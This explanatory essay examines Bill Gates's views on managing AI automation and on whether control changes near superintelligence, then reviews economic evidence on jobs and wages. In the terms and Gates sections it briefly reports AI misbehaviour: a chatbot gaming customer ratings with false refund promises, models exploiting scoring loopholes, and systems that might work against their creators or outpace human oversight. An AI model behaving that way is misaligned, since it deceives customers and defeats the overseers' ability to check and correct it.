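# Does the outcome of AI automation depend on how it is managed, and does control become a different problem near superintelligence?

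## The two questions and where they come from

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) turns out well for people may depend both on how societies manage the automation of work and on whether anyone can control AI systems that become far more capable than their makers. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, discussed both issues in a five-sentence answer in January 2015, in which he put them in order and gave a rough timetable.

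Bill Gates answered questions from Reddit users on 28 January 2015, and Pillay (2015) covered the session that day in *Bill Gates via Reddit*. One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* includes his full reply, which ignored the part about encryption. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He wrote that machines will at first do many jobs without being super intelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", but that a few decades later their intelligence will be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Elon Musk on this and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

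Gates makes three claims in that answer. The first is that machines that do people's jobs without being highly intelligent should be positive if people manage them well. The second is that later machines are dangerous because of how intelligent they are, and he does not say that good management would make them positive too. The third is that decades separate the two stages. If the gap is that long, a society can deal with jobs and wages first and spend a generation practising on improving machines before the harder problem arrives.

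Elsewhere in the session, Gates described what he expected of the early machines. He predicted that computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and that robots would master mechanical tasks like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient, according to the science magazine Cosmos. He was also working with Microsoft on a "Personal Agent" that would remember everything for its user. None of this requires a machine that can outthink people in general.

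Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had drawn a similar distinction the previous May, in an article for The Independent prompted by a Hollywood film about AI. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), they sorted the risks by how far off they were. The nearest was weapons that choose and eliminate targets on their own. In the medium term, they expected AI to bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. Further off, they saw machines of superhuman intelligence that repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good in 1965, and that might develop weapons people cannot understand. In summary, they wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled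 at all".

The two phrases are similar but differ in meaning. "Who controls it" concerns power, while "if we manage it well" concerns competence and policy. A country could manage automation very competently for the benefit of a few owners. The scientists were also more explicit than Gates about the later stage. Asking who controls AI assumes that somebody can, and they argued that this assumption might stop being true.

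### The terms

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines, whether or not a whole job disappears. When a payroll program takes over calculating tax deductions, the clerk who used to do it may still be employed to answer questions about payslips. Machines take over work task by task, but most public argument is about jobs.

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program on an ordinary phone beats every grandmaster but can only play chess. A superintelligent system would have a similar lead in law, medicine, engineering and persuasion as well. In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, used the word more loosely for systems that exceed human abilities "across almost all important cognitive tasks", and it saw a realistic possibility of such systems within five years, according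 to NDTV's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could 'Cause A Billion Deaths' Without Regulation*. That definition doesn't require a system to greatly exceed the best humans, so two forecasts of "superintelligence" can be about rather different machines.

The control problem is how to ensure that an AI system does what people intend, and how to correct or stop it when it does not. Cruise control is a simple, solved example, because the car holds the speed the driver chose and tapping the brake turns it off. Russell later used the phrase in the subtitle of his book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and adapted a chapter of it as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

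Alignment is the part of the control problem concerned with making a system's own aims match what its developers intend. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from customers. The chatbot may learn to promise refunds that the shop does not give, because such promises earn good ratings. Gates described the same fault in an October 2026 interview when he discussed reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives a score for its behaviour and adjusts itself to raise the score. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese digest of the interview, *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), he warned that a model may exploit any rule that its developers left out of the scoring.

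Oversight means that people or trusted tools check what an AI system does and can intervene. A bank employee who reviews a large transfer before it goes out, and can hold it, is exercising oversight. Developers normally want both oversight and alignment, because good alignment makes oversight less necessary and good oversight limits the damage when alignment fails. But automation tends to reduce oversight, since having a person check every step is slow and expensive. Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI* quotes Gates as saying that once AI produces error-free work, it can function "without a human checking in on it", and that companies will have every economic incentive to allow this.

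### What a difference in kind would mean

People generally agree that a more capable system is harder to control, but they dispute whether control becomes a different kind of problem near superintelligence. Many problems get harder in ways that more effort can handle. For example, a longer bridge needs more steel and more inspectors, and an engineer who knows short bridges can estimate roughly how much more. If control becomes a different kind of problem, methods that worked on weaker systems would stop working on stronger ones, however carefully people apply them.

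An editor checking a translation can catch more mistakes by rereading it carefully if she knows both languages. If she doesn't know the original language, she can reread the English ten times and learn whether it is fluent, but almost nothing about whether it is accurate. She then needs another method, perhaps a second translator she has reason to trust.

Checking an AI system's work has the same structure. Reviewing its output works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan. Testing it before release works only if it behaves in the test as it will afterwards. An off switch works only if someone notices in time that it is needed and the system has not found a way around it. These conditions hold so easily for a payroll program that nobody thinks about them, but they could fail for a system far more capable than the people checking it. According to NDTV, Turing Institute researchers warned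 about the first condition, saying that substantive human control could disappear if AI systems can devise strategies that institutions cannot adequately evaluate. This could happen without carelessness or a machine rebellion, because the people in charge could keep approving things they no longer understand.

This claim allows that control may still be possible, since new methods might work where the old ones fail. The words "at all" in the 2014 article also leave room for the worse case, in which no method works. The claim requires a threshold, a capability gap between system and overseer beyond which extra effort adds almost no safety. If there is no such threshold, and people can match each gain in capability with a proportionate gain in checking, then the two stages differ only in degree, and Gates's phrase about managing it well would apply equally to both.

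### How Gates changed his mind

Gates's view of the danger changed after 2015. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he still agreed with Musk and Hawking about AI in another Reddit session in March 2016. But by July 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, he was dismissing fears that the technology could destroy humanity or take over the world, according to Fortune (2023). He worried instead about misuse. PC Gamer quotes him from a podcast saying that the issue was people with ill intent having the more powerful AI, and not "the AIs getting out of control". He was still concerned about misuse in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted his view that a non-government group designing a bioterrorism weapon with open-source AI tools was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

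In August 2026, Bill Gates published a long essay on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). He called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad, and proposed taxes on AI, jobs reserved for humans and new institutions to run the transition. He was blunter in interviews about the essay. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, quotes him as saying that the current course has a "very high chance of a net negative outcome". He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that people in AI had for years named danger points at which the industry would stop and think, including easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, mass job loss and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He had thought loss of control would be "many years from now",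 but no longer believed it was so distant.

Gates seems to have been moved by his own experience with programming and by specialists' warnings about control, and the first is better evidence. In a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he named three moments when a new technology had astonished him: his first look at a graphical user interface in 1980, OpenAI's 2022 demonstration of what became ChatGPT, and a close look in 2026 at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He judged Claude Code to be in a meaningful sense better than he was at programming, which he has practised since boyhood and knows better than any other subject. On control, he relied on other people. He pointed GeekWire to a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group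 Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as these grow more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their creators. Because Gates's alarm about control reflects what specialists fear, it is a good reason to ask the question but adds little to the evidence for any particular answer.

Gates has since qualified it. In September, an interviewer on American television asked him whether AI had already gone out of control. He said no, because it is not yet running millions of robots and people can still switch the computers off (Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of ‘billion deaths’*). In October he told CNN that AI getting out of control remained "years away" (Watson, 2026, *Bill Gates Fearmongers “Grim” AI Cyberattack Surprises*). These answers seem to conflict with his remark on the GeekWire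 podcast in August that "we're seeing lack of control". *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, notes that AI systems already act occasionally in ways their designers did not intend. In August he was probably referring to isolated failures of this sort, and in the later interviews to a general inability to correct or stop the systems.

Even with these qualifications, the 2015 timetable, which put the control problem decades after machines had taken over a lot of jobs, no longer holds. Gates told the British newspaper The Observer in October that questions of control and alignment would become very serious in three to four years, according to Vesti.bg's *Бил Гейтс за ерата на AI*, a Bulgarian report of the interview. The same month he told another interviewer that his big concern was "this 20-year transition period" of winners, losers and disruption,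 which people must get through before they reach abundance (Business Today). Together, the two figures imply that the control problem would become serious with about sixteen years of upheaval in work left.

The stages have also come to overlap in another way. In 2015 Gates defined the first stage as machines taking jobs without being superintelligent. In the October interview he gave superhuman intelligence as the reason white-collar skills will stop being scarce. The fruit-picking robots have been slower to arrive. In the August essay he judged robots to be behind AI and expected them to begin competing with people at some physical tasks by the end of the decade. Machines have taken on intellectual work before physical work, and intellectual work brings them closest to the second stage.

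Gates still thinks the outcome depends on how AI is managed. He told GeekWire that innovation may be a net negative "if it's not managed properly", and in *My open letter to Congress about AI* he urged lawmakers to help manage the technology. But in 2015 he expected a good result and mentioned management as a condition, whereas he now expects a bad one unless governments act.

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models can work for long stretches with little supervision, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Vesti.bg, Gates told The Observer that AI now surpasses people in mathematics, science and engineering and will soon lead discoveries in those fields.

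The first question is whether the outcome of automation depends on how companies and governments manage it, or whether the technology and the market largely determine it regardless. The second is whether control becomes a different problem as AI systems approach superintelligence, so that methods that work now will fail however well people apply them, or remains the same problem on a larger scale.

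## Three views of what decides whether automation turns out well

When Gates says "if we manage it well", he assumes that management makes a difference, which not everyone accepts. Some economists think the result of automation depends on which machines companies and governments choose to build and how they share the gains. Others expect markets to create new work for people whatever the machines take over, as they did after farming shed most of its workers. A third view, more common among technologists, is that competition leaves nobody a real choice, so attempts to steer the technology only delay it.

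### Choice and institutions decide

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, are the best-known defenders of the institutional view. Their case starts from a model that describes production as a range of tasks instead of a set of jobs. In the model, firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used it in *Automation and New Tasks* to break down changes in employment in American industries.

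A new technology can change the demand for labour in three ways. The displacement effect is the loss of demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the gain in demand when machines that are cheaper than workers lower the price of a product. Customers then have more to spend on it or on other things, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. The reinstatement effect is the gain in demand when new tasks appear that people do better. At a payroll company, software might take over the tax calculations (displacement), lower prices might bring in more clients who want to talk to an adviser (productivity), and the firm might need someone to protect the salary data from hackers (reinstatement).

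Some arithmetic shows how the three combine. Suppose that workers do 60% of the tasks in an economy and earn 60% of its output. The simplest version of the model makes these two figures equal. If output is 100, workers receive 60 between them. New machines then cut the workers' part of the tasks to 50%, so they receive half of whatever the economy now produces. The average wage is

wage = labour share × output ÷ number of workers

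and with employment fixed it rises only if 0.5 × output is more than 60. Output therefore has to grow by more than 20% before the average worker gains anything. Now suppose that new tasks bring the workers' share back up to 55%. The condition becomes 0.55 × output > 60, and growth of about 9% is enough. Restoring half of the lost tasks cuts the growth that workers need by more than half.

Machines that take over a tenth of all tasks are unlikely to raise output by 20%. If they do those tasks for a fifth less than the workers did, costs across the economy fall by about 2%, and output rises by roughly the same amount, at least until investors add more machines. Workers' total pay then falls from 60 to 51, a wage cut of 15%. Economists call this "so-so" automation, because it replaces people without saving much. With self-checkout, for example, the shop pays fewer cashiers and customers do the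 scanning, but groceries hardly get cheaper. Workers may therefore have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from an excellent one, which would at least make everything much cheaper.

The number of new tasks therefore matters a great deal. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates an economy in which the labour share dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks arrive, or about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The higher share has a small downside in the simulation, because households that live on wages save less, which leaves the country with less capital. But the modellers assumed that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones. They also chose the number of new tasks themselves, so the result shows how much the labour share depends on that number, but not how many new tasks to expect.

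The institutional economists turn to history. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that wages rise when output per worker rises. They describe cases from about a thousand years in which wages did not follow. Medieval mills and better farming raised output in Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. Eli Whitney's cotton gin made cotton far more profitable in the American South, and planters responded by expanding slavery. In the British Industrial Revolution, real wages hardly rose for decades while working hours got longer. According to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century. The mills needed workers with nimble fingers who would put up with miserable conditions more than they needed skilled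 weavers, so they hired children and unmarried women.

British wages did rise later in the century. Railways paid better than most other work, and manufacturers and offices needed technicians, clerks and accountants. The book gives as much weight to power as to technology. Workers organised unions, won the vote and gained reforms, which let them claim part of the higher output. On this account, the decades after the Second World War went well in rich countries because new tasks kept pace with automation and unions could bargain, and the years after 1980 went worse because both conditions weakened. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of American national income fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, and its share of manufacturing income from 74% to 46%. Labour's share had risen over the first eight decades of the 20th century, when there was also plenty of automation.

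The history is persuasive evidence that progress does not automatically benefit workers. It is weaker evidence that choices decide the outcome, because new tasks that Parliament did not plan, such as the railway clerk's, arrived in the same decades as new political power, and their effects are hard to separate.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* applies the argument to AI. It calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It sorts technologies into five kinds: those that make workers better at their present tasks, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert people do experts' work, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers. For example, a tool that helps electricians install cables faster reduces their earnings if the price of installation falls faster than the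 amount of cabling rises.

Their main illustration uses three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, which would all help keep aircraft or spacecraft flying but would affect mechanics very differently. The first gives instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them, and mechanics' pay falls because airlines no longer need their training. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder faults, although beginners who use it will compete with veterans. The third trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workforce to undercut.

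Acemoglu and colleagues think firms aren't already buying more of the helpful tools because the incentives of both buyers and developers get in the way. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know, and economists call the excess a rent. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, but their work would be worth $30 an hour anywhere else. A machine that does the same job for $35 an hour saves the firm $5, so the firm buys it. The economy loses $5 an hour, because it spends $35 to free up work worth only $30 elsewhere. Managers may also want automation because it weakens a union's bargaining position.

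The leading AI companies have built their expertise and sales around automation software. Start-ups will follow them if building on their platforms and selling them new technology pays better than the alternatives. Tools that extend workers' expertise may need years of investment, while automation products are ready to sell now. The economists also point to the field's culture. AI researchers have long treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed people at everything, as their highest goal, which gives those pursuing it little reason to build tools such as a better assistant for electricians.

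Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into each kind of tool, and that their evidence is anecdotal. In the Brookings Institution version of their paper, they wrote that the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. Their evidence supports the weaker wording in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, where they wrote that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

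They also assume that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas an adviser can help while making mistakes, as a stethoscope helps a doctor without diagnosing anything. So they expect AI to be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them in many jobs, and they doubt that AGI is close. This argument was reasonable in February 2026, but it weakens each time models get better at finishing long tasks without help.

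The most damaging objection to the institutional view is that nobody knows what to steer towards. The economist Joshua Gans wrote that he did not know what pro-worker AI was, and doubted after reading the paper that anyone did. Some of the paper's own examples support his doubt. The American patent office gives its examiners an AI search tool. The economists tentatively call it pro-worker if examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons, and merely labour-saving if they get through the files faster. An assistant for cleaners, designed to support workers with disabilities, is in their view probably close in technology to the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They attribute the difference to intention, and they can't predict whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant in the same way. If experts can't classify a tool that is already in use, a government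 official is unlikely to classify one that doesn't exist yet.

They answer, in effect, that governments don't have to judge individual tools. Public money already pays for much of health care and education, where human judgement matters most, and a tax code can stop favouring machines over wages without anyone defining "pro-worker". The arithmetic above supports their case, since moving a few percentage points of tasks changes the outcome for wages a lot. This makes steering workable as a policy, but nobody has yet measured whether markets undersupply helpful tools.

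### Markets adjust by themselves

People who trust markets to handle AI usually start with the example of American farming. The share of American workers on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today, and no ministry planned what work people would do instead. Their account of this history is slightly inaccurate.

When machines make a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. If a shirt takes half the labour and shoppers buy three times as many shirts, employment in shirtmaking goes up. This did not happen in farming, because people don't eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Farm jobs disappeared for good, and households spent the savings on cars, medicine, schooling and restaurant meals. The industries that supplied these needed more workers, and the farmhands' children found work in them because farm machines could not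 do those jobs.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in June 2026 that AI will displace some jobs and create others because "when technology increases supply, human ambition often generates more demand", according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'*. Microsoft sells AI to employers, so Smith has an interest in believing this, but the historical record supports him. Autor and several co-authors estimated in 2024 that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940.

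Acemoglu and colleagues take that estimate as proof of how much depends on new tasks, while the market's defenders take it as proof that new tasks appear without anyone arranging them. The details don't fully support either side. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including factory and office jobs. After 1980, much of it was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree, so it mostly didn't go to the people who were losing factory and clerical jobs to automation.

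*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a more exact account of how markets adjust. It separates jobs at existing firms from jobs at new ones during the spread of computers in the United States. From 1982 to 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million. Data on established companies alone would therefore have shown two decades of decline in a growing economy. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all employees. A typical group of new firms still had about 80% of its original jobs after five years, counting the firms that failed.

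This is a useful warning about where to look, but it doesn't prove that automation created the new jobs. Firms are always closing and being founded, so after twenty years the newer ones will have a large share of employment in any healthy economy. Esposito and Zhang tried to get closer to an answer by comparing industries with more and less exposure to automation patents. In the more exposed industries, established firms had clearly fallen behind by 1982. The market view depends most on new firms making up that loss, which is also where the evidence is weakest. They seemed to make up some of it by 1998, but the margin of error on that estimate is larger than the estimate itself.

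They also built a model in which a firm uses AI for a task whenever the computing power plus the human time for review and correction costs less than having a person do the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and six minutes to review. If AI takes over half of such tasks, a product that needed 100 hours of work needs 55. Customers would have to buy about 82% more of it for the firm to need as many hours as before, unless new products create enough work to replace the lost hours. In the simulations, new products do so after a delay. A sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years causes a dip of only 0.25%, which disappears after about seven years.

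So speed matters a great deal in this model. The market does well if AI spreads slowly, but people also disagree about how fast it will spread. The model also leaves out what the institutional economists care about most, which is that some people can lose wages while others collect the profit. This can't happen in the model because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the firms.

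Gates disagrees with the market view because he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions. Those removed some jobs and created others that needed human thinking, but AI can do much of the thinking itself. Tractors replaced farmhands but couldn't keep accounts or teach. If AI can learn new tasks as fast as firms invent them, the tasks behind the reinstatement effect will go to machines. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that Gates also expects AI to spread through the whole economy, leaving little room for one industry to take in people who lost jobs in another. The move out of farming also took generations, which gave workers and schools time to adapt.

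Comparative advantage is economists' old answer to this. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Even if AI were better at everything, it would likewise make sense to use scarce computing power where AI's lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. The logic is sound, but it shows only that people will have something to do, not how much they will be paid for it. Gates has written of a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. That worker could keep the job by accepting $10, and then less each time robots got cheaper. Comparative advantage protects wages only as long as machines remain scarce or expensive, or customers insist on a person.

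The disagreement is over the human review time in Esposito and Zhang's model. As long as people have to check AI's output, more AI work means more checking, and growth in demand can bring back a good part of the lost hours. If AI becomes reliable enough to check itself, as Gates expects, the hours spent checking disappear too. The market's defenders are right about every earlier technology, but none of those could check its own output.

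Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar forecast, though they have no wish to protect jobs. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, they point out that web developers in 2000 wrote by hand what later took a few lines of code, yet the number of software engineers grew. They expected AI to shift engineers towards planning, testing and coordination before it replaced many of them. But they saw this as a stage that would end when AI could do everything an engineer does at a computer, and they founded their company, Mechanize, to bring that about.

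### Competition decides

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems learn office jobs, and its stated aim is the "full automation of the economy". Its founders defend that aim with an argument about history in *The future of AI is already written*, which compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". They argue that people can put up barriers, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

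Mechanize's founders begin with simultaneous invention. If separate people keep inventing the same thing at about the same time, removing any one inventor would change little. The argument is older than Mechanize. Kelly (2010) cites a collection of parallel inventions in which five men have a claim to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. The founders extend the argument to whole civilisations, noting that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

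The founders then address cases where governments have stopped or slowed a technology. Many countries restrict nuclear power, which the founders say is possible because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The argument is therefore narrower than its opening suggests. It holds that societies can do without a technology when something else works about as well, but not when the technology gives its owners an overwhelming advantage. The founders put AI that fully replaces workers in the second group. They argue that AI that only assists people will be common for a while, then lose to systems that don't need the person.

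Gates describes the same pressure within a single industry. HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* (2026) quotes his warning that "Robots and AI combined can create a vicious cycle", in which one company automates and lowers its prices, and its rivals have to follow. If wages make up 40% of a firm's costs and robots halve the wage bill, the firm can cut its prices by 20%. A competitor with a 5% profit margin cannot match that and keep its staff, even if its owner wants to, so the cycle can occur without anyone being greedy or careless.

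Gates draws the opposite conclusion to Mechanize. No company can escape the cycle alone, but a rule that binds all of them removes the advantage of going first. This is why he wants governments to tax AI and reserve some jobs for people. The cycle is harder to stop between countries because they have no common government to impose such a rule. Fried quotes Gates as saying that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but does not expect one. He therefore partly agrees with Mechanize about the pace of the technology, but disagrees about what people can do with the results.

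Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a rival kind of company, so both sides are arguing for their own business. His most interesting example is the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica put on toys but not on carts or wagons, even though the Maya built wide, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. He takes this to show that the best solution to a problem does not always appear just because the ingredients are there. He adds that renewable energy could not compete with coal until governments and investors had supported it through years of losses. He also complains that the theory can't be proved wrong, because whenever a society goes without a technology, the theory's defenders can decide that the technology was never decisive.

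The complaint is fair, but the examples are weaker evidence against Mechanize than Drago supposes. Mesoamerica did without carts while it was cut off from societies that had them, so its example is weak evidence about a world in which every company can see what its rivals use. Renewable energy is a better example, because people did change the order in which technologies became competitive, but it succeeded by becoming cheaper. To repeat that with AI, developers would have to build tools that make a worker with AI more productive than AI alone, and maintain that advantage as AI improves. Drago thinks this is possible for a long time if developers concentrate on what AI does badly, while Mechanize's founders think the advantage is temporary.

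Countries that adopted the same technology offer a better test because they let us check the essay's two claims separately: that everyone ends up with roughly the same machines, and that choices therefore hardly matter. The first claim holds up well, since computers and industrial robots spread through all the rich economies, whatever their politics. The evidence for the second is weaker. Labour's share of income fell and inequality rose across much of the industrialised world, which suggests a common cause, but Acemoglu and colleagues describe the rise in American inequality as extreme by comparison. Robots also seem to have eliminated fewer jobs in Germany than in the United States. The poorest regions, which have the least automation, don't have the highest labour shares either. In 2020 workers received about 60% of output in North America and 43% in North Africa. This comparison is loose,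 since the two regions differ in nearly everything, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more machines always mean less for workers.

Mechanize's founders could reply that employers in all these countries still needed people. German unions could bargain over robots because the factories would stop without their members. If machines can do all the work, a strike threatens nobody, and the institutions that made the difference in the 20th century may stop working. This is a serious objection, and we can't test it against history because no country has ever automated everything. But it applies only to workers' bargaining power. A government that can tax the owners of machines, or own some machines itself, can share out the income without strikes, provided voters can still make it do so.

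The essay also says little about whether full automation would be good. Keller, who describes himself in *Water Above the Ocean* as a believer in technological determinism, accepts much of the reasoning about history but notes that the founders spend only a paragraph and a half on why full automation would turn out well. Whether the outcome is good makes no practical difference to what anyone should do unless people can change some of it, in which case the missing argument is the one that matters.

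### What would tell the views apart

The three views lead to different expectations about things that economists can observe.

| View | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions decide | Countries with similar AI diverge in wages and labour share, in line with their taxes, bargaining rules and training | Labour's share falls by about the same amount everywhere, whatever governments do |
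| Markets adjust | Existing firms cut jobs first, then new firms hire at comparable pay, even where governments do little | New firms grow large with hardly any staff, or displaced workers find only much worse-paid jobs |
| Competition decides | Firms and countries that hold back lose ground and give way within a few years | A restriction lasts for decades without ruining those who keep it, or workers with AI go on outperforming AI alone |

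Employment alone is a poor measure of how well automation has turned out. A country could keep everyone employed while wages fall. On a careless reading of the market view, that would be a success, but it is what supporters of the institutional view fear. Wages and the labour share are better measures, especially the wages of people who lose a job to AI and have to find another.

The three views are also hard to tell apart using early employment data. Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to AI and its job gains or losses up to early 2026. Their model predicts this for a technology that spreads gradually, but so would a theory in which AI has no effect on employment. A rise in layoffs wouldn't settle the question at first either, because all three views allow for job losses at existing firms. They differ on whether new firms in the following years will hire the people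 who were laid off or give the work to machines from the start.

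## What jobs and wages show so far

Industrial robots are the best-studied case of the same technology being adopted in countries with different institutions. American and German factories bought much the same machines from the 1990s onwards, and economists have measured the effects on local workers. The evidence on AI covers less than four years, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists first have to establish whether there is any effect to compare across countries.

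### Robots in the United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. It calculates each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area already had. Comparing places by how many robots they have would mislead, because a factory may buy robots when business is booming or when it is in trouble. If carmakers nationwide add 50 robots per thousand workers, and 10% of a town's workers make cars, the town's exposure is 5 robots per thousand workers, whatever its own managers decided. The paper also uses the spread of robots in European industries to predict their spread in American ones, which filters out causes specific to the United States.

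"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. For every million adults, 600,000 of them employed, that means 600 robots and 2,000 fewer people in work, or a little over three per robot. The losses inside an exposed area were roughly twice as large, but the rest of the country gained something from cheaper goods. The estimates changed little after allowing for Chinese imports, which hit many factory towns in the same years and could also have explained the losses.

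Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner used the same kind of exposure measure for Germany from 1994 to 2014, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). They also tracked individual workers through social security records. Each robot led to the loss of about two manufacturing jobs, or some 275,000 in all, according to the 2017 version of their paper. New service jobs fully offset this loss. Workers already in the exposed factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often with different tasks. The burden fell mostly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

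German workers did not fare worse than American workers, even though Germany had far more robots, about 7.6 per thousand workers in 2014 against 1.6 in the United States. The institutional explanation is that German employers have to deal with works councils (elected employee representatives with a say over dismissals) and with unions that will accept slower wage growth in exchange for secure jobs. This often made it easier to retrain a machine operator than to dismiss one. But the 2017 version also found that robots raised productivity in Germany without raising average wages, so labour's share of income fell. German institutions seem to have protected jobs much better than they protected that share.

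The comparison is only suggestive, because it involves two countries that differed in many ways besides labour law. Germany exported cars and machinery, including robots, so cheaper production could win it customers abroad, while American manufacturers were losing ground to imports. The American study ends before the financial crisis, whereas the German one continues for several years after it and spans a major reform of unemployment benefits. Both studies also compare regions within one country, so they can't measure the effect of a national institution, which affects all the regions at once. To credit works councils with the difference, economists would need data from many more countries, or a change of rules in one of them.

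### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks. Software developers and receptionists rank near the top, and cleaners near the bottom.

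Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The headline figure is the distance between the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The shortfall is still growing; it was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and the most exposed group grew by about 4%. This is far from mass displacement, but it is bad for people leaving college.

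The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, much as German factories did when they installed robots. Young workers already in those jobs haven't been losing them at a higher rate, and the rate at which they leave has fallen. Dismissing people is expensive and unpleasant even in the United States, so it makes sense that a new technology would first affect people who don't have a job yet. Pay hasn't diverged in the same way, although the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares.

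Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Where users mostly hand over whole tasks, young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of this kind of use (roughly how far a typical occupation is from the average). Where users mostly ask for help with work they go on doing, there was no such fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This fits the claim of Acemoglu and his co-authors that the kind of tool matters. It doesn't show that employers had a choice, because some work, such as bookkeeping, may be easier to hand over than work such as family therapy.

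Interest rates are one rival explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Technology firms' excessive hiring during the pandemic doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap is about as large when those firms or computer occupations are excluded. Allowing for remote work, which may make juniors harder to train, narrows the gap to about 15 points.

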